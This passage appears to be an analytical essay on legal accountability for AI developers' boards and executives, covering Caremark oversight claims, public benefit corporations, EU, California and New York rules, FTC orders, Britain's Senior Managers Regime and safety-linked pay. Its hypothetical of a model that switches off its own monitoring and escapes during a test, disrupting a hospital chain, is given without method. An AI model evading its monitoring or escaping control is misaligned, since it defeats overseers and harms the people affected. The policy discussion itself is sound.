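Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats the courts' description of a Caremark claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Before they can question anyone under oath, shareholders need detailed evidence of what directors knew. They must also overcome the board's right to decide whether the company sues, and then prove bad faith.

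A 2022 case about the software company SolarWinds shows how much neglect the law tolerates. Russian hackers had used the company's product to break into US government agencies. The full board had allegedly not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack was discovered. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim anyway, because a board committee was responsible for cybersecurity and the committee's poor reporting did not amount to bad faith.

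Even when directors settle, they rarely pay with their own money. Boeing's insurers covered the whole $237.5 million settlement over the 737 MAX. Directors still have reasons to avoid such a case, including years of litigation and damage to their reputations, but these deter them much less than the threat of losing their savings would.

Minutes are often the most important evidence. In 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' inspection rights, and shareholders can now usually obtain only formal documents, such as minutes and papers sent to the board. If a year of these documents contains no reference to a serious danger, a judge may infer that the directors never discussed it. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) advise boards to record their deliberations and what they did in response.

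In the hypothetical hacking-test case, useful minutes would state that the model scored 54% against a limit of 60%, that the engineer thought better tools might add ten points, and that the directors asked for a retest within two weeks. An entry that said only "The committee discussed model safety" would help nobody. The detailed entry protects directors who act on it and can be used against those who don't. Regular management reviews make both outcomes more likely because they produce dated records that have to be addressed at the next meeting.

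### An AI board that never discussed the danger

Suppose staff at a Delaware AI developer write ten reports in a year warning that its newest model can switch off its own monitoring. The model later escapes during a test and disrupts a hospital chain. The company loses $2 billion to compensation and cancelled contracts, and its shareholders sue the directors. The outcome of the suit would depend heavily on what oversight the board had set up and what it knew.

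| What the documents show | Likely result |
|---|---|
| No committee, no regular discussion of safety and no rule that managers must report dangers | The claim probably survives an early dismissal, as at Blue Bell |
| A safety committee met every quarter, but managers never passed on the reports | The claim against the directors probably fails, because they had a system and did not know |
| The committee read the reports and deliberately did nothing | The claim is fairly strong |
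| The committee read the reports, questioned the staff and accepted the risk | The claim probably fails, even if the decision was a bad one |

The second row is the most worrying because it describes a likely failure. If a committee meets on schedule but hears only good news, its members have decent legal protection, but the committee does little to protect anyone else. The law would put more pressure on the executives who withheld the unfavorable reports if shareholders could overcome the obstacles that ended the case against Fairhurst.

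### Harm to outsiders when nobody broke the law

The Caremark duty protects the company, so it protects people outside the company only indirectly. If an escaped model killed people but cost the developer almost nothing, shareholders would have little to recover on the company's behalf. Victims could sue the company for negligence, but they would have to prove that its carelessness caused the harm. The damages from a large enough catastrophe could also exceed the company's assets.

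It is also unclear whether the duty applies to a danger when the company has broken no law. In 2009, the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for missing the risks of subprime mortgages, because judging business risk is the directors' job. In the SolarWinds case, it mattered that the hackers, and apparently not the company, had broken the law. Mayer Brown, however, reads the McDonald's decision on directors as extending oversight to all risks, and to protecting stakeholders who matter to long-term shareholder value. Customers and staff fit that description, but people who never dealt with the company may not.

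California's SB 53 could considerably strengthen the Caremark duty. The law makes large developers' own safety frameworks binding, so a board that ignores a breach of the framework is also ignoring a breach of the law, which is much closer to what happened at Blue Bell. No court appears to have tested this argument, and a developer could weaken it by writing a vaguer framework.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

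Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's commercial company. Anthropic explains in its prospectus that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The people whose interests directors must balance include those a model might injure, even if they have never been customers.

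Delaware gives directors great freedom in striking the balance. They meet the duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. The people affected can't enforce the duty because, under the statute, directors owe them no duty based on the public benefit.

Only shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against the public benefit. In a private company, those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. A 2% stake in OpenAI was worth about $10 billion at the valuation of about $500 billion implied by its October 2025 restructuring. In a listed company, they need only 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore opened such suits to far more investors, including small funds that care about safety.

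Under the statute, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't bring a suit to enforce the directors' balancing duty on its own, because it has only one share, which carries no right to profits. The OpenAI Foundation easily qualifies with 26% of the commercial company, though it could replace the directors instead. Unless the charter provides otherwise, failing to balance properly doesn't count as disloyalty, so a charter clause can protect directors from damages. A successful plaintiff would be more likely to get a court order than money.

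The main practical benefit of the public benefit corporation form is probably the legal protection it gives directors. If directors hold back a profitable model because it might hurt people, shareholders will find it very hard to argue that they neglected their duty. The form allows such caution but does little to require it. OpenAI's agreement with California is stricter because it requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

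### New rules in Europe, California and New York

Three sets of rules deal more directly with how a developer governs risk. All of them place their duties on the company.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance duty | Assign and document responsibility for severe risks, and report assessments to the board | Publish and follow a framework that covers internal governance | Similar to California's |
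| Who is covered | Developers that choose to sign | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Reporting | Serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two to 15 days depending on the harm | Critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |
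| Whistleblowers | Protection under a separate EU directive | Protection for staff who manage critical safety risks, and an anonymous internal channel | No special protection, but general state labour law applies |
| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

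The EU code is the most specific about a company's internal structure. Signatories promise to report assessments to the board, a duty Gomez and colleagues trace to commitment 8, and to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money and authority. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways.

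SB 53 is vaguer about who should be responsible, since a company's framework only has to describe its "internal governance practices". The law's most useful provision for boards may be that companies must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Companies will find it hard to avoid reviewing their internal models regularly, but management can still prepare the summaries without involving directors.

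California's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks. An ordinary engineer who discovers a problem may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. New York's general law also covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Since a developer may have a dangerous model without breaking any law, California should extend its protection to everyone who works at a developer, including contractors.

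For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum penalty is $1.5 billion. A $1 million fine in California is 0.002% of that revenue, far less than the likely cost of delaying a major release by a day. The state laws can still matter because they create public duties that shareholders, journalists and other regulators can use. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which makes their future less certain.

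None of the three requires the chief executive to certify personally that the company's safety claims are true. US law has required this kind of certification for company accounts since 2002, and an executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can go to prison. A similar certificate for a risk assessment would be harder to judge, because there are no agreed standards for measuring catastrophic AI risk. But executives could at least certify that they have read the full test results and haven't withheld any from the board.

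### Enforcement against OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have unusual power over OpenAI because a charity controls it. Attorneys general protect the public's interest in charities, so they can investigate the OpenAI Foundation and sue its directors for neglecting its mission. The October 2025 memorandum gives California more specific promises to enforce. If OpenAI ignored its safety committee's order to halt a release, the state could ask a judge to make the company comply without proving that the model was dangerous.

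Good judgment would be much harder to enforce. A committee that reads the evidence and approves a risky model has arguably done what the memorandum requires. An attorney general can demand the documents, but few state lawyers can tell whether a committee asked good questions about a hacking test. The promise of resources for the Foundation is also hard to police from outside, since the Foundation's own board judges what it needs.

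California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*. The same office enforces SB 53 and the memorandum, so it is well placed to examine whether OpenAI followed its framework and whether the Foundation's directors supervised it. OpenAI has since asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. The campaigners reply that the company's own reforms are still voluntary.

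On October 14, 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) formally demanded records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The demands are part of an investigation into whether leading AI companies are putting consumers at risk. They resemble subpoenas and do not mean that either company broke the law. The FTC's powers cover unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act more easily on a false claim about safety than on a reckless decision that a company described honestly.

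The FTC has changed how companies govern themselves before. Its 2019 settlement with Facebook imposed a $5 billion penalty and required an independent privacy committee on the board. Only that committee could remove the staff responsible for compliance, and Mark Zuckerberg had to certify personally that the company was complying. In 2022, the FTC went further with Drizly, an alcohol delivery service that had exposed customers' data. The order bound the chief executive by name and required him to set up a security programme at any future company he ran that collected data on enough people. The FTC could seek similar terms from an AI developer, but only if it first found a violation or the company agreed to settle.

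### Senior managers in British banking

After the financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because responsibility was spread across many committees. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, was designed to prevent this. Regulators must approve each senior manager in advance. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing that there are no gaps between them. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can punish the manager responsible for that area, provided they show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

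In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and the failures that followed locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB got good enough evidence that its supplier was ready to run the system. An AI executive who accepts a research team's assurance that a model is safe, without asking how the team knows, makes much the same mistake.

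The evidence on the regime's effects is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. But these firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey didn't measure whether banks became safer. Regulators have fined very few senior managers under the regime. That could mean managers are behaving better, or that cases are too hard to prove.

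There is better evidence that personal liability in general changes behaviour. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, when bank managers could lose their own wealth if the bank failed. New marital property laws protected part of a household's wealth, but only if the couple married after the laws changed. Banks whose managers had married later, and so had less to lose, borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. When a banker married has little to do with how cautious he was, so the comparison is reasonably close to an experiment. However, AI executives may not know which of their models are risky, whereas bankers can judge the risk of a loan fairly well.

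AI regulators could adopt the map of responsibilities without the fines. At OpenAI, a map would have shown which executive was responsible for the lack of monitoring on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, or that nobody was. The team that saw early warning signs in May 2026 would also have known whom to call.

Fines matter more if executives expect regulators to catch them. An executive who thinks only about money will hide a problem if the gain G is greater than the penalty L multiplied by the probability p that someone finds out. To deter them, the penalty must satisfy

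L > G / p

If hiding a bad test result brings a $2 million bonus and the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to deter this, which few executives could pay. If internal auditors and protected whistleblowers raise the chance to 50%, a penalty just over $4 million is enough. Real executives also care about their reputations and about not hurting people, but the calculation suggests that legislators should improve detection before they raise the fines.

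### Paying executives for safety

Companies can create a milder form of personal accountability through pay. In 2024, after a US government review criticised its security, Microsoft based a third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' cash bonuses on cybersecurity. Chief executive Satya Nadella also asked for a smaller bonus and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay that year still rose 63% to $79.1 million because most of it came from shares. The cut showed that he took responsibility, but it is unlikely to have changed his incentives much.

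Depending on how safety is measured, executives can earn safety bonuses even in a year with a fatal accident. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, and nine of the 11 people killed in the 2010 explosion worked for it. The company told shareholders that it had achieved an "exemplary statistical safety record" that year and paid its executives safety bonuses, because the formula counted the rate of incidents and their potential severity across all its rigs. After a public outcry, the executives gave the bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

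An AI developer could pay executives for repairs that an auditor has confirmed, and hold back a large part of their shares for several years. The board would cancel those shares if it learned that an executive had withheld a serious warning. A disaster alone should not trigger the penalty, since that would punish people who reported the danger and were overruled.

Even well-designed bonuses will have little effect on founders. Anthropic's co-founders own so much of the company that a bonus is trivial by comparison. Pay is more likely to influence the heads of research, product and security, who have less wealth and more direct control over what the board hears.

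### Does personal liability just breed paperwork?

The usual objection to personal accountability is that frightened people protect themselves instead of the public. Medicine provides good evidence for this. In a 1996 study, the economists Kessler and McClellan looked at elderly American heart patients in states that had limited doctors' malpractice liability. Hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering a good deal of care mainly to avoid lawsuits.

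Executives could respond in the same way, by producing long risk assessments that nobody reads and seeking outside opinions they expect to be reassuring. The British government evidently thinks the Senior Managers Regime has some of this problem, since in 2025 it proposed halving the regime's administrative burden. Good candidates may also refuse the riskiest jobs, and a chief risk officer who fears a fine might object to every release until colleagues stop listening.

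In AI, legal liability probably does more harm by discouraging people from recording their concerns than by creating paperwork. Liability under the Caremark duty often depends on what people knew, so a cautious lawyer may tell researchers not to put their worries in writing, and engineers' warnings would then go unrecorded. A good rule would protect anyone who promptly reports a danger in writing, even if their own mistake caused it, and reserve personal penalties for executives who hide a warning or arrange not to receive one.

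Paperwork has some value when it records a real decision. Blue Bell's directors would have spent far less time reading a monthly page of listeria results than they later spent in court. A director should be able to use any new document to stop something. A one-page list of overdue safety repairs, with the name of the executive responsible for each, would clearly meet that standard.
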